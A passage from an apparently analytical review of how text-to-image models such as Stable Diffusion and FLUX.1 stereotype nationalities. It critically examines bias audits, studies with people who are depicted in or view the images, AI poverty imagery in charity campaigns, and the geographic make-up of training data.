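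### Iranian, Indian and Mexican faces

Dehdashtian and colleagues generated 2,000 pictures for each nationality with each of three models. ChatGPT suggested stereotypes to look for and wrote two sentences for each, one describing a person with the attribute and one describing a person without it. CLIP then determined which sentence each picture matched better. These are some of the results, in percent:

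| Nationality and attribute | Real rate used | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian, man | 50 | 98 | 99.8 | 83.6 |
| Iranian, turban | 0.2 | 27.3 | 69 | 38.2 |
| Iranian, beard | 34 | 96.6 | 99.7 | 83.5 |
| Iranian, traditional clothes | 50 | 96.2 | 94.1 | 56.1 |
| Indian, man | 51 | 78.5 | 78.1 | 31.6 |
| Indian, tilak or bindi (forehead marks) | 50 | 61.7 | 59.3 | 86.7 |
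| Mexican, man | 48 | 95.1 | 85 | 50.1 |
| Mexican, moustache | 25 | 77.8 | 34.1 | 84.7 |
| Mexican, sombrero | 50 | 56.6 | 17.6 | 58.6 |

The Iranian results are the most striking. For "a photo of an Iranian person", the models mostly produced images of middle-aged or old men with long beards, who often looked like clerics in turbans and religious dress. The objection about recognisable features doesn't justify this, because a picture can suggest Iran in many ways without a turban.

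Dehdashtian and colleagues conclude that newer models generally have lower stereotype scores, with exceptions. The exceptions are large. Averaged over the five attributes listed for each nationality, the scores for Iranians rise from 47 points for Stable Diffusion 2 to 55 for Stable Diffusion 3, then fall to 31 for FLUX.1. The averages for Mexicans fall from 33 to 9, then rise to 32 (after correcting a subtraction error in the published table). For Indians, all three models average 8 or 9.

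The researchers also suggest that stereotypes are worse for countries with fewer internet users, because the web has fewer pictures of those countries. India has 881 million users, Mexico 97 million and Iran 78 million. Three countries would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six. The FLUX.1 averages above don't follow that order, since Mexicans score slightly higher than Iranians.

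A score that measures skew in only one direction can miss skew in the other. FLUX.1 drew 31.6% of Indians as men, so about 68% were women, 19 points above the real-world rate. The score is zero because ChatGPT's list included "man" but not "woman". Midjourney's 94 women in 100 pictures of Americans would also score zero on a list like that.

CLIP's error rates are too low to explain the main results. On a large collection of celebrity photographs, it classified beards correctly 83% of the time, moustaches 95% and hats 96%. The researchers didn't report its accuracy for turbans. An error of a few percentage points would matter for Indian turbans, where the real and generated shares are 2% and 2.2%, but not for Iranian ones.

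A smaller test combined nationality with an occupation. Stable Diffusion 3 drew 78% of doctors as men when the prompt gave no nationality, but 98% of Indian doctors and 100% of Iranian doctors. Adding the nationality undid most or all of whatever had made the doctors more balanced. Dehdashtian and colleagues infer that rebalancing the training pictures can't solve the problem, because nobody can collect enough examples of every combination. They don't give the real share of men among Indian or Iranian doctors, but 100% would be too high for any country with female doctors.

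### Where the real rates come from

The real-world rates are the weakest part of OASIS. Dehdashtian and colleagues took them from censuses and online statistics where they could, but the appendix names a source only for doctors in the United States. It also gives 40% as the share of Iranians who are "old", without saying what age counts as old. For attributes without precise statistics, such as traditional clothing, the team assumed a rate of 50%, reasoning that wearing it is a choice.

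The 50% rule treats two options as equally common, which they may not be. The same rule evidently produced the 50% figure for sombreros, so Stable Diffusion 3 gets a perfect score of 0 even though it puts sombreros on more than one in six Mexicans. If the true share were 1%, it would score about 17, and FLUX.1 would score about 58 instead of 9. The paper also uses 50% for Mexicans wearing any kind of hat, and both figures can be right only if every Mexican in a hat is wearing a sombrero. The rule also brings back the parity standard that the new definition was supposed to replace.

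Better statistics would solve only part of the problem. A census can count men and women, but no country records how many of its people are wearing a hat at a given moment, let alone when photographed. OASIS covers only people, and settings are no easier to compare with real-world rates. Many censuses record what houses are made of, which would be a reasonable baseline for generated houses, but the share of a country's roads that are paved is a poor baseline for generated images of cars, because most cars are in places with better roads.

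I would therefore trust the scores for gender and Iranian turbans, treat those for beards and moustaches as rough, and disregard those based on the 50% rule. The generated shares are still informative without a baseline. For example, 59% of the Mexicans in the generated images wear sombreros, which is obviously too many.

### Matching the rate without variety

A model could match the real share of male doctors by drawing the same man and the same woman over and over. OASIS therefore includes a second measure, the Weighted Alignment Score (WALS), for how much the pictures vary along an attribute. It starts from the CLIP embeddings of all the pictures and uses singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to find the main directions $u_i$ in which they are spread out and the size $\sigma_i$ of each. It then finds the direction of the attribute by subtracting the text embeddings of the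 two descriptions:

$$\delta A = \mathcal{E}_T(d^+) - \mathcal{E}_T(d^-), \qquad \text{WALS}(A) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i\,\delta A^{T}u_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sigma_j}$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_T$ is CLIP's text encoder, $d^+$ and $d^-$ describe the presence and absence of the attribute, and $k$ is the number of directions. The score is high if the pictures differ mostly in ways that match the attribute.

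FLUX.1's images varied more in hats and turbans than in beards and moustaches, while the reverse was true for Stable Diffusion 2. Stable Diffusion 3's images tended to vary little for all three nationalities, even where its stereotype scores were low. GeoDiv also found less variety in newer models.

The formula as printed has a flaw, because each direction $u_i$ could equally well point the opposite way, which would change the sign of its contribution and so the total. Using absolute values would fix this, and the researchers may have done so in their code. Until someone checks the code, the comparison between models is only suggestive.

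### Tracing the association inside the model

Two other tools in OASIS look for the origin of the stereotypes. Stereotypes from Optimized Prompts (StOP) searches for words that the model associates with a nationality. The researchers grouped similar pictures with a clustering algorithm and picked out groups with an obvious stereotype. A language model then extended the phrase "This is a photo of" with a couple of words or word pieces, and the search kept the caption $s$ that best matched the $n$ pictures $I_i$ in the group:

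$$s^* = \underset{s}{\arg\max}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\left(\mathcal{E}_T(s), \mathcal{E}_I(I_i)\right)$$

where $\mathcal{E}_I$ is CLIP's image encoder. For FLUX.1's pictures of Iranians, the best captions included "Imam" and "Sheikh". For Mexicans they included "brero", a piece of "sombrero", and for Americans "Democrat" and "border counselor". When the researchers gave such captions back to FLUX.1, it produced pictures much like the original ones.

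The search finds words that CLIP associates with the finished pictures. It does not examine FLUX.1's internal workings, so it describes what the model drew but not why. Feeding the captions back adds little, because any competent model would draw a man in religious dress for "Imam".

The Stereotype Propagation Index (SPI) does examine the generation process. In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, each step changes the latent by an amount called the velocity, $v_t$. At each step, the researchers calculated what the velocity would have been for a prompt describing the attribute ($v_t^+$, for "old", say) and for one describing its absence ($v_t^-$, for "young"). The index is the cosine similarity

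$$\text{SPI}(A,t) = \cos\left(v_t,\; v_t^{+} - v_t^{-}\right)$$

A positive value means that the step makes the person look older, and a negative value means the reverse.

The stereotypes appeared early in the generation process. In one picture of an Iranian, age and beard took shape in the first three steps and gender at the seventh, and hardly anything changed after the twentieth. Projections of the final picture from the first step alone showed a turban and beard even when the finished picture had neither.

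This is the better evidence that the models start from a stereotyped idea of an Iranian. The first step starts from pure noise and moves towards an average of what the model has learned for the prompt. But diffusion models generally settle the large shapes in a picture before the details, so the turban may appear early only because it is large. Measuring an attribute that isn't a stereotype, such as glasses on an Iranian, would have provided a comparison. SPI also shows when the turban enters the picture, not whether the training pictures or the model overrepresent it.

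### Software developers and the word "amplifies"

Bianchi and colleagues say in their paper's title that image generation "amplifies" stereotypes, and their main numerical evidence is about jobs. They generated 100 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4 for each of ten occupations, using prompts such as "A photo of the face of a software developer". They labelled each face with the method they used for household objects, but took the averages from real portraits of people who identified as White, Black or Asian. The method classed 99% of the generated software developers as white, compared with 56% of software developers in US labour statistics for 2021.

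None of these prompts named a nationality. The comparison shows that the model exaggerated the share of American software developers who are white when the prompt didn't specify race. The researchers gave no real-world rates for cars, houses or soldiers, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model exaggerated poverty in Ethiopia or war in Iraq.

With 100 pictures, a gap of 43 points is too large to be explained by chance. The racial labels are less certain because the method classed every face as White, Black or Asian, including faces that an observer might call Latin American or South Asian. For some other occupations, the model reversed real differences instead of exaggerating them. In the US figures, a larger share of cooks than of chefs identify as white, but the model made most chefs white and most cooks non-white. The researchers link this to prestige, because chefs earn nearly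 twice as much as cooks.

Bianchi and colleagues chose the United States as their baseline because its official statistics use these categories, earlier research had found American norms in similar models, and, they say, the training dataset came from there. The last reason applies better to CLIP's training data than to Stable Diffusion's, which came from LAION in Germany. A worldwide baseline would probably widen the gap between the images and real-world rates, because many software developers work in India and China.

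Whether a model appears to overrepresent a group can depend on the population used for comparison. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) compared faces from eight image models with the world's population, about 11% of which it classifies as White. Three of the models generated White faces more than 80% of the time. A model that generated them 56% of the time would match the White share of American software developers, but that would still be about five times the White share of the world's population.

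A recent audit shows the same problem with Stable Diffusion. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, tested fast versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5, Google's Imagen 4 and FLUX.1 with occupations, American places and surnames. They measured the distance between the generated racial shares $P$ and the US census shares $Q$ as

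$$\text{TVD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{x}\lvert P(x)-Q(x)\rvert$$

which is 0 for identical shares and 1 for shares with no overlap. Stable Diffusion was furthest from the census, at 0.452 on average, against about 0.31 for each of the others. But it drew many Asian people, so its pictures looked more like the world's population than the American one.

Images of software developers had become fairly accurate. Mucher and colleagues report a cumulative distance of 0.25 across the three models, whereas the distance calculated from the 2022 figures is at least 0.43 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 alone. The two distances aren't strictly comparable because the new audit used different racial categories and a different classifier, which was unreliable for Hispanic people. Still, the best-known example of amplification no longer describes current models well.

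A nationality word makes the choice of baseline easier, because "Iranian" says which country's rates to use.

### Whether pictures should match reality

Even perfect statistics wouldn't settle what the pictures should show. Mucher and colleagues point out that only 5% of US lawyers are Black. An accurate model would produce a Black lawyer in one of every twenty pictures of lawyers, which could reinforce the exclusion behind that figure. They decline to recommend accuracy as the benchmark and leave the decision to the schools and other institutions that choose the software. Nationality raises the same problem. Accurate pictures of a poor country would show a lot of poverty, and people who live there might reasonably want to see something else.

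In GeoDiv, Basu and colleagues considered whether the ideal set of pictures should emphasise affluence or represent the full range of living conditions, and chose the full range "to promote inclusivity". On their five-level scale, a perfect score for variety would require a fifth of Norwegian houses to look impoverished and a fifth of Nigerian ones to look luxurious. Real photographs don't meet this standard either. They scored 0.61 for variety in maintenance, well above the models' average of 0.34, but about the same as the generated pictures for variety in affluence.

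Accuracy and variety can conflict badly. If the GeoDiv formula were applied to whether Iranians wear turbans, Stable Diffusion 3's rate of 69% would score 0.86 for variety, while the real rate of 0.2% would score 0.01. An even spread is a sensible aim for conditions that are common in every country, such as modest and comfortable houses, but not for rare features.

Jha and colleagues set no target, writing that not all stereotypical attributes are undesirable and that they do not aim to advocate "stereotype-neutral generation". They think the developer should decide based on the use and the harm it might cause. That makes sense for a sombrero, which suits a folk festival poster better than an article about Mexican engineers. This approach is harder to apply to Stable Diffusion because people run it on their own computers, so its developers can't know what each picture is for.

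Demographic accuracy matters more for some prompts than for others. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) took up this question in *Fact-or-Fair* after Google's Gemini drew people of colour in Nazi-era uniforms. They separate objective queries, which test knowledge of the world, from subjective ones, where a model shouldn't apply a group's statistics to an individual, and they prove that factuality and fairness trade off against each other. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) measures this trade-off for 756 groups of participants in real historical events, whose demographic make-up is recorded. "A photo of an Iranian person" falls between the two types of query. The prompt is for one person, who could look like almost anyone in Iran, but a user who makes a hundred such pictures will get a false impression of how Iranians dress if two thirds of them show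 turbans.

The system in *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) instead lets users choose a target, such as equal shares, the shares in a particular region or their own figures, and then has Stable Diffusion produce pictures in those proportions. This makes the standard explicit, but most people will probably keep the default. In the experiments, the default was global statistics where available and equal shares otherwise.

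## Studies of people who are depicted and people who view the images

Several research teams have used focus groups, interviews and rating tasks to find out whether people think the images of their country are wrong, and why. Researchers can't learn this from an automated audit, which can count details such as turbans and dirt roads. Fewer teams have tested whether the images change what viewers believe.

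### South Asian focus groups

For *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri, Shelby and colleagues gathered 36 people who knew Pakistan (15), India (13) or Bangladesh (8) well. Seventeen were academics, and nine worked in museums, the arts or similar fields. They met in groups from the same country for two 90-minute sessions. Between the sessions, participants suggested prompts, and the researchers, all Google employees, turned these into a set of 120. They ran each prompt on two of four models (Stable Diffusion, DALL-E, and Google's Imagen and Parti) and kept the first two pictures from each. In the second session, each participant reviewed four or five prompts, with four pictures for each.

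The researchers concluded that the models reproduce an outsider's gaze on South Asia, and one Indian participant compared the pictures to a tourist's photos. For "People spending their day in Peshawar", Stable Diffusion and DALL-E produced dusty streets and signs of poverty. A Pakistani participant had hoped to see the city's markets, frescoes and old woodwork. In the images for "Political protest in Pakistan", every man wore a shalwar kameez, a long shirt over loose trousers, and most wore prayer caps, although Pakistani men commonly wear Western clothes.

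The images can also reflect a non-Western outsider's view. Bangladeshi and Pakistani participants complained that the models treated India as the standard for the whole region. Pictures for "Bangladeshi Language Day" contained Hindi text, and pictures of the Bangladesh Liberation War showed soldiers in turbans who looked like an Indian army. Participants in the Indian groups raised this problem much less. An audit of stereotypes like ViSAGe would probably miss it too, because the Hindi text is a factual error about Bangladeshis.

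The images also misrepresented caste, the system of inherited rank in Indian society. The prompt "Daily life of a Dalit person", which refers to the people at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, produced images of dirt, hardship and poverty. "A Dalit family celebrating Diwali in their house" produced images of an upper-caste celebration. A Dalit academic pointed out both problems. Participants from an oppressed caste described such portrayals in depth, while others did not, so a panel of Indian annotators with no Dalit members could easily overlook them.

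Sometimes the place name had too little effect. Prompts about people eating street food in Lahore and Varanasi still produced pictures centred on white people. Someone checking only for stereotypes of Pakistan would count those pictures as a success.

Qadri and colleagues used a purposive sample, choosing participants for their knowledge rather than to represent a population. They acknowledge that four pictures per prompt can't show how often anything occurs. Some complaints don't depend on frequency. Hindi text in a picture of Bangladesh's Language Day is wrong however rarely a model produces it, because the day commemorates protests for the Bengali language, and one knowledgeable person is enough to establish the mistake. Peshawar does have dusty streets and rickshaws, so a complaint about pictures that show them depends on how often they appear.

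The participants may also have been quicker to object to depictions of poverty than other South Asians would be. They all spoke English, and the researchers suspect that many were upper-class city dwellers. They had spent the first session discussing good and bad portrayals of their cultures, which probably made them more alert to clichés. But poverty wasn't the only complaint. One Indian participant said that the pictures made the villages of Adivasis, India's Indigenous peoples, look dirty, but that real ones are clean even where people are poor.

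### How much local colour people want

Participants wanted places to be recognisable, but they disliked many of the things that make them recognisable to foreigners. One Indian participant complained that pictures of children eating street food in Varanasi could have shown any small town. They also objected to the usual media image of India, with chaotic traffic and cows in the street.

Participants also disagreed about which cultural markers pictures of a city should include. The participant who disliked the Peshawar pictures wanted old architecture and cultural stalls, while another Pakistani participant complained that city scenes showed only old open markets and left out modern, upscale ones. A model could not satisfy both in a single picture, but it could across a hundred. Participants also said that headscarves were fine in pictures of Eid, a religious festival, but not in every picture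 of Muslim women. These responses suggest that a marker should appear when the prompt calls for it and otherwise only some of the time, a more useful rule than adding or removing markers everywhere.

Participants also disagreed about whether better pictures would be good. One Indian participant hoped that image generators would draw attention to neglected folk art. Another feared that easy imitations of kalamkari, a traditional Indian textile art, would push its makers further into obscurity. A Pakistani participant thought there was already so much media that the models could never represent people fairly, and wondered whether it would be better to opt out.

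### Users and their own nationality

Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024), in *I don't see myself represented here at all*, studied reactions to pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 only. They used the "front-facing photo" prompts from Ghosh and Caliskan's earlier audit and generated 50 pictures per prompt. They interviewed 14 users of the model from 12 countries and showed each one the pictures for two prompts that matched their identity, such as "person from Egypt" and "woman from Egypt".

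A Canadian man of Asian descent found nobody he identified with in either of his two sets of images. A Pakistani woman said that almost everyone in hers looked rural. An Egyptian woman thought the model depicted Egypt "only in Pharaoh terms", and a Chinese woman noticed people in face masks, which she linked to Covid. The safety filter had replaced eight of a Venezuelan woman's 50 pictures of "a woman from Venezuela" with black squares, and she was too angry to talk for the first few minutes of the task. Ghosh and Caliskan had already counted such squares, but their count didn't measure the effect on people who share the depicted identity.

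One interview shows why a complaint that a group is missing from the images should be checked against that group's share of the population. An Indian man thought it made sense for most of the pictures to look rural, since most Indians live in the countryside, but he expected one or two to show someone urban like him. About a third of Indians live in towns and cities, so a representative set of 50 pictures would include around 17 of them.

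A Bangladeshi woman found the pictures of women accurate but was disappointed to see nobody from her Indigenous community, even though she knew she belonged to a small minority. By the official count, such communities make up about 1% of Bangladesh's population, so a set of 50 drawn at real-world rates would include none of them about 60% of the time ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$). Matching those rates would therefore not solve her problem, although it would solve the Indian man's.

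The researchers also asked 133 crowdworkers to judge 50 pictures generated for "person" with no further description. Each worker chose 20 and arranged them in a diamond, with the closest match to their expectations at the top and the furthest at the bottom. The researchers then compared these choices with how closely each picture resembled the other 49, a measure of how typical it was of the model's output.

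Workers put the third most typical picture in one of the bottom three places 55 times, compared with about eight times expected by chance. The picture they most often put in the top three was only the 40th most typical, which the researchers take as evidence of a wide gap between what users expect and what they get. But only 19 of the 133 workers put that picture in the top three. The workers agreed far more about what "a person" shouldn't look like than about what one should, so there was no single expectation for the model to match.

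The interviews and the similarity scores don't always support each other. The Venezuelan woman said of the pictures she saw, "They all have the same nose!" Ghosh and colleagues treat the similarity scores as confirmation, reporting that each picture's average similarity to the rest of the set ranged from 0.62 to 0.79. But the range for plain "person" was 0.67 to 0.83, so the pictures of Venezuelan women were slightly more varied by this measure. The scores therefore don't confirm her observation, though they may not capture similarity between noses.

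The study included only one or two people per country, and the researchers don't claim that any of them spoke for a nation. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2024) studied a single country in more depth in *Do Generative AI Models Output Harm while Representing Non-Western Cultures*, where five focus groups from different Indian subcultures discussed pictures made from English prompts. They proposed the term "exoticism" for pictures that exaggerate some features of a culture at the expense of accuracy. A follow-up, *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, also found exoticism in pictures of Indigenous people in rich Western countries, so the problem isn't limited to the Global South.

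### Insiders and outsiders

Basu and colleagues' survey asked people only about their own country. In *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024) compared residents' judgements with those of people elsewhere. They hired 20 annotators in Africa, 17 in Europe and 23 in Southeast Asia, and collected more than 65,000 annotations. The pictures showed bags, cars, cooking pots, dogs, plates of food and storefronts. Some were photographs from the GeoDE dataset, and the rest came from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and a second model, with prompts such as "car in Africa" or just "car".

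For 6,600 of the pictures, one annotator from each region said which regions had similar objects and, separately, which had similar backgrounds. Residents were more likely than outsiders to recognise their region in real photographs. They accepted plain bags and ordinary streets that outsiders found too nondescript.

The generated pictures gave more mixed results, but many of the disagreements between residents and outsiders involved stereotypes. Outsiders often accepted rural scenes and basic infrastructure as typical of Africa or Southeast Asia when residents did not. They were also more willing than residents to accept saucy pasta and meals of meat and potatoes as European food. Annotators in Africa even said that some pictures for "cooking pot in Africa" showed no cooking pot, while annotators elsewhere said that they did.

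Twenty-three annotators explained how they had decided which region a picture showed. They mentioned buildings, vegetation, religious art and the people in the background, and those in Europe relied on buildings, nature and people more than the others did. One annotator in Europe recognised Africa by houses that "were not developed", and one in Southeast Asia recognised Europe by whether a place was "classy or elegant". Some had looked up pictures on Google, which introduces the web's own skew into a test meant to detect it. When a picture showed only a bare floor, one annotator couldn't assign it to any region. A car maker's logo may be the same everywhere, so people have to identify the place largely from the setting.

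Because only one person per region judged each picture, a disagreement over a single picture may reflect a difference between two individuals rather than between two continents. The annotators in Africa lived in Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa, and a Nigerian may know little more about a street in Kenya than an Italian does. The question was also lenient, since an outsider who marks a dirt road as similar to African roads may mean only that Africa has dirt roads.

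The study still casts doubt on any audit that relies on raters from one part of the world, such as ViSAGe's offensiveness scores, which came from raters in North America. It also casts doubt on automated scoring. Hall and colleagues used CLIP to measure how well each picture matched the name of its region. The scores were two to five points higher for generated pictures of Africa and Southeast Asia, many of them strongly stereotyped, than for generated pictures of Europe or for real photographs. A developer who chose the model with the highest score could therefore choose the one that most exaggerates stereotypes.

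### Effects on viewers

The main concern about stereotyped pictures is that they will change how people see a group. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, by a team at New York University Abu Dhabi, tests whether they do. The researchers first measured how alike SDXL makes people of the same race. They generated 1,000 pictures for each of six races, converted the faces into embeddings with a face-recognition network, and calculated the average cosine similarity within each race. Middle Eastern faces were the most alike, at 0.61, and White faces the least.

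As with CLIP, some of that similarity could have come from the measuring network. But when the researchers retrained SDXL on varied portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr, the Middle Eastern score fell to 0.41 on the same measure, so much of the original similarity must have been in the pictures.

The team then ran four preregistered experiments, with plans published in advance. Participants were US residents whose first language was English. Each saw six pictures, either from standard SDXL or from a retrained version with more varied output, and then estimated a percentage. A separate group of 135 people answered each question without seeing any pictures.

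| Participants estimated the share of | Standard pictures | Varied pictures | Effect of standard pictures, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chefs, dietitians or journalists in the US who are White | All White | One person of each of six races | No significant change |
| Accountants, tailors or mathematicians in the US who are men | All men | Half men | Higher estimates |
| Middle Eastern men who have beards | All bearded | Varying amounts of facial hair | Higher estimates |
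| Middle Eastern women who cover their heads | All covered | Half covered | Higher estimates |

The varied pictures lowered the estimates for all four questions. Telling participants that the pictures came from an AI system rather than an artist made no significant difference, so labeling pictures as AI-generated may not protect viewers.

The preprint's main text reports significance levels but not how many percentage points the estimates moved. The planned sample size was large enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. Many comparisons have p-values below 0.0001, which with about 135 people per group would imply a difference of roughly that size or more. If guesses about beards had a standard deviation of 20 points, half a standard deviation would be 10 points. The results for the Middle East are less uniform than the text suggests, because the chart marks one comparison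 for beards and one for head coverings as not significant, in addition to the comparisons about the label.

The experiments show that six pictures can shift an estimate made moments later, but not that the shift lasts until the next day. Participants had to describe the facial hair in all six pictures before estimating how many Middle Eastern men have beards, which drew their attention to the beards and may have hinted at the answer. Someone who has just seen six bearded men might also reasonably treat them as a small sample.

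The researchers assume that higher estimates are more biased, but this is also unclear because they did not compare the estimates with the real share of Middle Eastern men who have beards. If people who see no pictures guess too low, the stereotyped pictures would make their guesses more accurate. US labour statistics could settle this for the questions about jobs.

Other experiments on viewers also concern race and gender rather than nationality. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants saw Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures of financial managers, 85% of them White men, while a control group saw abstract fractals. *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* reports five experiments on which pictures 2,994 US adults chose. Participants made fewer biased choices when fewer of the available pictures were stereotyped,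 but awareness of the problem alone didn't always reduce biased choices. None of these experiments tested the effect most relevant to nationality words, which is whether pictures of huts and dirt roads make people think Ethiopia or Nigeria is poorer than it is. It would be easy to test with the same method.

### Poverty pictures in charity campaigns

Arsenii Alenichev, a researcher at the Institute of Tropical Medicine in Antwerp, has collected more than 100 AI-generated pictures of extreme poverty that individuals or charities have used, for example in campaigns against hunger or sexual violence. Down's report for The Guardian, *AI-generated 'poverty porn' fake images being used by aid agencies*, describes pictures of children huddled in muddy water and a crying African girl in a wedding dress. Critics use "poverty porn" to mean pictures that exploit suffering to attract attention or donations.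 Alenichev, de Laat and colleagues (2025) call the generated kind "poverty porn 2.0" in *The ethics of global health communication in the artificial intelligence era*.

The collection shows that these pictures reach the public, but not how common they are, because Alenichev gathered examples of extreme poverty rather than a sample of all the pictures charities publish. Health Action International's *Poverty porn and AI* calls the trend deeply worrying but adds that not all global health organisations have followed it or even considered doing so.

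The pictures are also weak evidence of the models' defaults, because someone who wants a hungry child on cracked earth can ask for one. PetaPixel's *Aid Agencies Are Using AI Images Instead of Real Photos* (2025) reports that stock-photo websites are filling up with pictures from Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and other generators. A charity that buys one of these may never see the prompt. The stereotype could have come from the model, the person who wrote the prompt, or the buyer who picked that picture over others.

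Charities have practical reasons to use generated pictures. *The elephant in the room*, a commentary on global health images, notes that they can protect the anonymity of vulnerable people, and that many consider them cheaper and more ethical than sending a photographer. But a generated picture can still misrepresent a country, even though no real child was photographed for it. Charities can protect anonymity without using stereotyped images such as cracked earth or an empty plate.

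The commentary also argues that the stereotypes come from the millions of biased photographs of Africa that had filled the internet for decades and were used to train the models, rather than from a glitch. It acknowledges that it is unclear exactly how the models break down and reuse those photographs.

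## What the training data show of each country

If Stable Diffusion simply repeats its training data, the stereotypes should already be in the pictures and captions it learned from. In February 2026 Abhipsa Basu, who had led the survey of residents and *GeoDiv*, published *Where Do Images Come From?* with five colleagues. It was the first large count of the countries that such captions mention. They found very few pictures from Africa and South America, but that shortage doesn't show whether the existing pictures are stereotyped. What those pictures show depends on who took them, who captioned them and which ones LAION kept.

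### Which countries the captions mention

Basu's team chose words for 20 common things, including houses, kitchens, cars, roads, beaches, flags and wedding dresses, and searched three English-language collections for captions containing each word. The collections were Re-LAION2B-en (a cleaned-up release of the English part of LAION-5B), DataComp1B and Conceptual Captions 12M. They took up to a million captions per word from each collection.

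Identifying a caption's country takes more than a search for country names, because "Buffalo" can be a city or an animal, and there is a Cambridge in both England and Massachusetts. The researchers therefore used Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick out any place the caption mentioned. A program then looked up the ten most similar names in GeoNames, a public database of places, and Gemini used those candidates to choose a country or return none. On 5,000 hand-labelled LAION captions, about 91% of the countries this method assigned were correct, and it found 93% of those it should have found.

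An image with the word "house" in its caption may show the family inside. To remove such images, the team paid people to label about 600 images for each word and trained a classifier on their labels.

Across the three collections, the United States, Britain and Canada account for 48% of the captions that name a place. African countries account for 3.8% and South American ones for 1.8%, although about 19% of the world's people live in Africa and 5% in South America. The gap can be far wider for a single object. The LAION sample contained 30,818 American kitchens and 144 Moroccan ones. Relative to population, American kitchens were more than 20 times as common.

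The number of captions from a country has a correlation of about 0.82 with its gross domestic product (GDP). The paper concludes that wealthier countries appear more often, but the correlation with GDP per head is only 0.22 in the LAION collection. The size of a country's economy matters much more than how rich its inhabitants are. The United States has both the largest economy and a huge number of captions, so it may account for much of the correlation with total GDP by itself.

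For houses, the correlation with GDP is 0.28. Europe supplies 61% of the house captions that name a place and North America 22%, perhaps because British estate agents put the town in their listings. One of the paper's examples advertises a four-bedroom detached house in Rochester. Houses get into the data when somebody has a reason to post and describe them online, often to sell them.

The team also compared the captions with real-world figures for eight of the objects. For houses, they used the number of households in each country and found that 47.5% of countries had less than two thirds of the pictures that their share of the world's households would predict. The United States had too many pictures for most objects, while Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti often had too few. Some of the other baselines are rough. The one for mountains is a country's average elevation, which counts a high, flat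 plateau as mountainous.

More than half of the captions name no place (55% in the LAION collection and 58% in the other two). The share without a place name is 83% for kitchens but only 13% for islands. The country is also hard to identify from the pictures. The researchers tried two programs that guess where a photograph was taken, and the better one named the right country for only 20% of kitchens.

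These unlabelled pictures probably strongly affect the default image. If most of them come from North America and Europe, the model will learn what "a kitchen" looks like from them without learning that the kitchen is American. That would explain why Bianchi and colleagues got North American kitchens when they named no place.

The language of the captions changes the balance between continents. These are the shares, in percent, of LAION captions that name a place:

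| Continent | English | Spanish | Greek | Japanese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 42.8 | 18.0 | 20.2 | 14.7 | 2.8 |
| Europe | 30.8 | 40.9 | 47.4 | 10.3 | 3.0 |
| Asia | 16.7 | 11.0 | 21.6 | 70.4 | 92.6 |
| Oceania | 4.4 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Africa | 3.7 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| South America | 1.6 | 26.4 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

Version 1 of Stable Diffusion was trained mainly on pictures with English captions, so it missed most of the South American pictures with Spanish captions. Captions in either language supply almost no pictures from Africa. Captions in Swahili, Arabic or French might add some, but the use of English can't be the main reason for the shortage of pictures from Nigeria or Kenya, where English is an official language.

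### Roads in Norway and Mexico

A thousand varied photographs of a country's streets could teach a model more than a million photographs of the same street. Basu's team therefore measured variety as well. They converted the pictures of each object in each country into CLIP embeddings and calculated the Vendi score, an estimate of how many different pictures a set effectively contains:

$$V = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

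Here $N$ is the number of pictures, and the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K/N$, where $K$ is the table of similarities between each pair of pictures. A set of ten completely different pictures, with ten copies of each, would score 10.

Countries with more pictures tended to have more varied ones, but the average correlation was only 0.54. Part of this trend may be because a larger set is more likely to include something different. Norway and Mexico go against the trend. The LAION sample had 715 pictures of Norwegian roads, with a variety score of 8.82, and 274 of Mexican roads, with a score of 13.98.

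The captions show why the higher score isn't necessarily good for Mexico. Those for Norway are mostly about mountains, scenery and bridges, while those for Mexico are more varied and include police and migrants. The Norwegian pictures mostly show roads in various landscapes, and the Mexican ones also show people and cars. Mexican roads seem to appear in the data partly as news, while Norwegian roads appear as scenery, so a model that reproduced both sets perfectly would still associate Mexican roads with trouble.

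This evidence is illustrative. It covers one object in two countries and consists of sample pictures and charts of the most frequent words in the captions. The study examines what the photographs of each country look like only by comparing them with generated pictures. It therefore doesn't show what share of the Ethiopian houses in LAION have mud walls, which is needed to decide whether the model repeats its data or exaggerates them.

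### Who takes the pictures and what they write

Flickr provides the best evidence on who photographs African countries, and it is one of the 25 most common sources of the LAION pictures that scored highest for attractiveness. For *Flickr Africa* (2023), Naggita, LaChance and Xiang searched the site for the names of every African country and of four European countries with populations similar to those of African countries. Switzerland had 129,518 photographs with a recorded location, 18 times as many as Sierra Leone.

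They then compared where each photograph was taken with the home the photographer had listed on Flickr, using 2,000 pictures per country. Foreigners had taken 2.7 times as many pictures of Sierra Leone as locals had, and 4.4 times as many of Djibouti. In Switzerland, Finland and Cyprus, locals had taken more than foreigners. Across the full collection, though, foreigners outnumbered locals in Switzerland too, by 1.4 to 1, compared with 4.3 to 1 in Sierra Leone.

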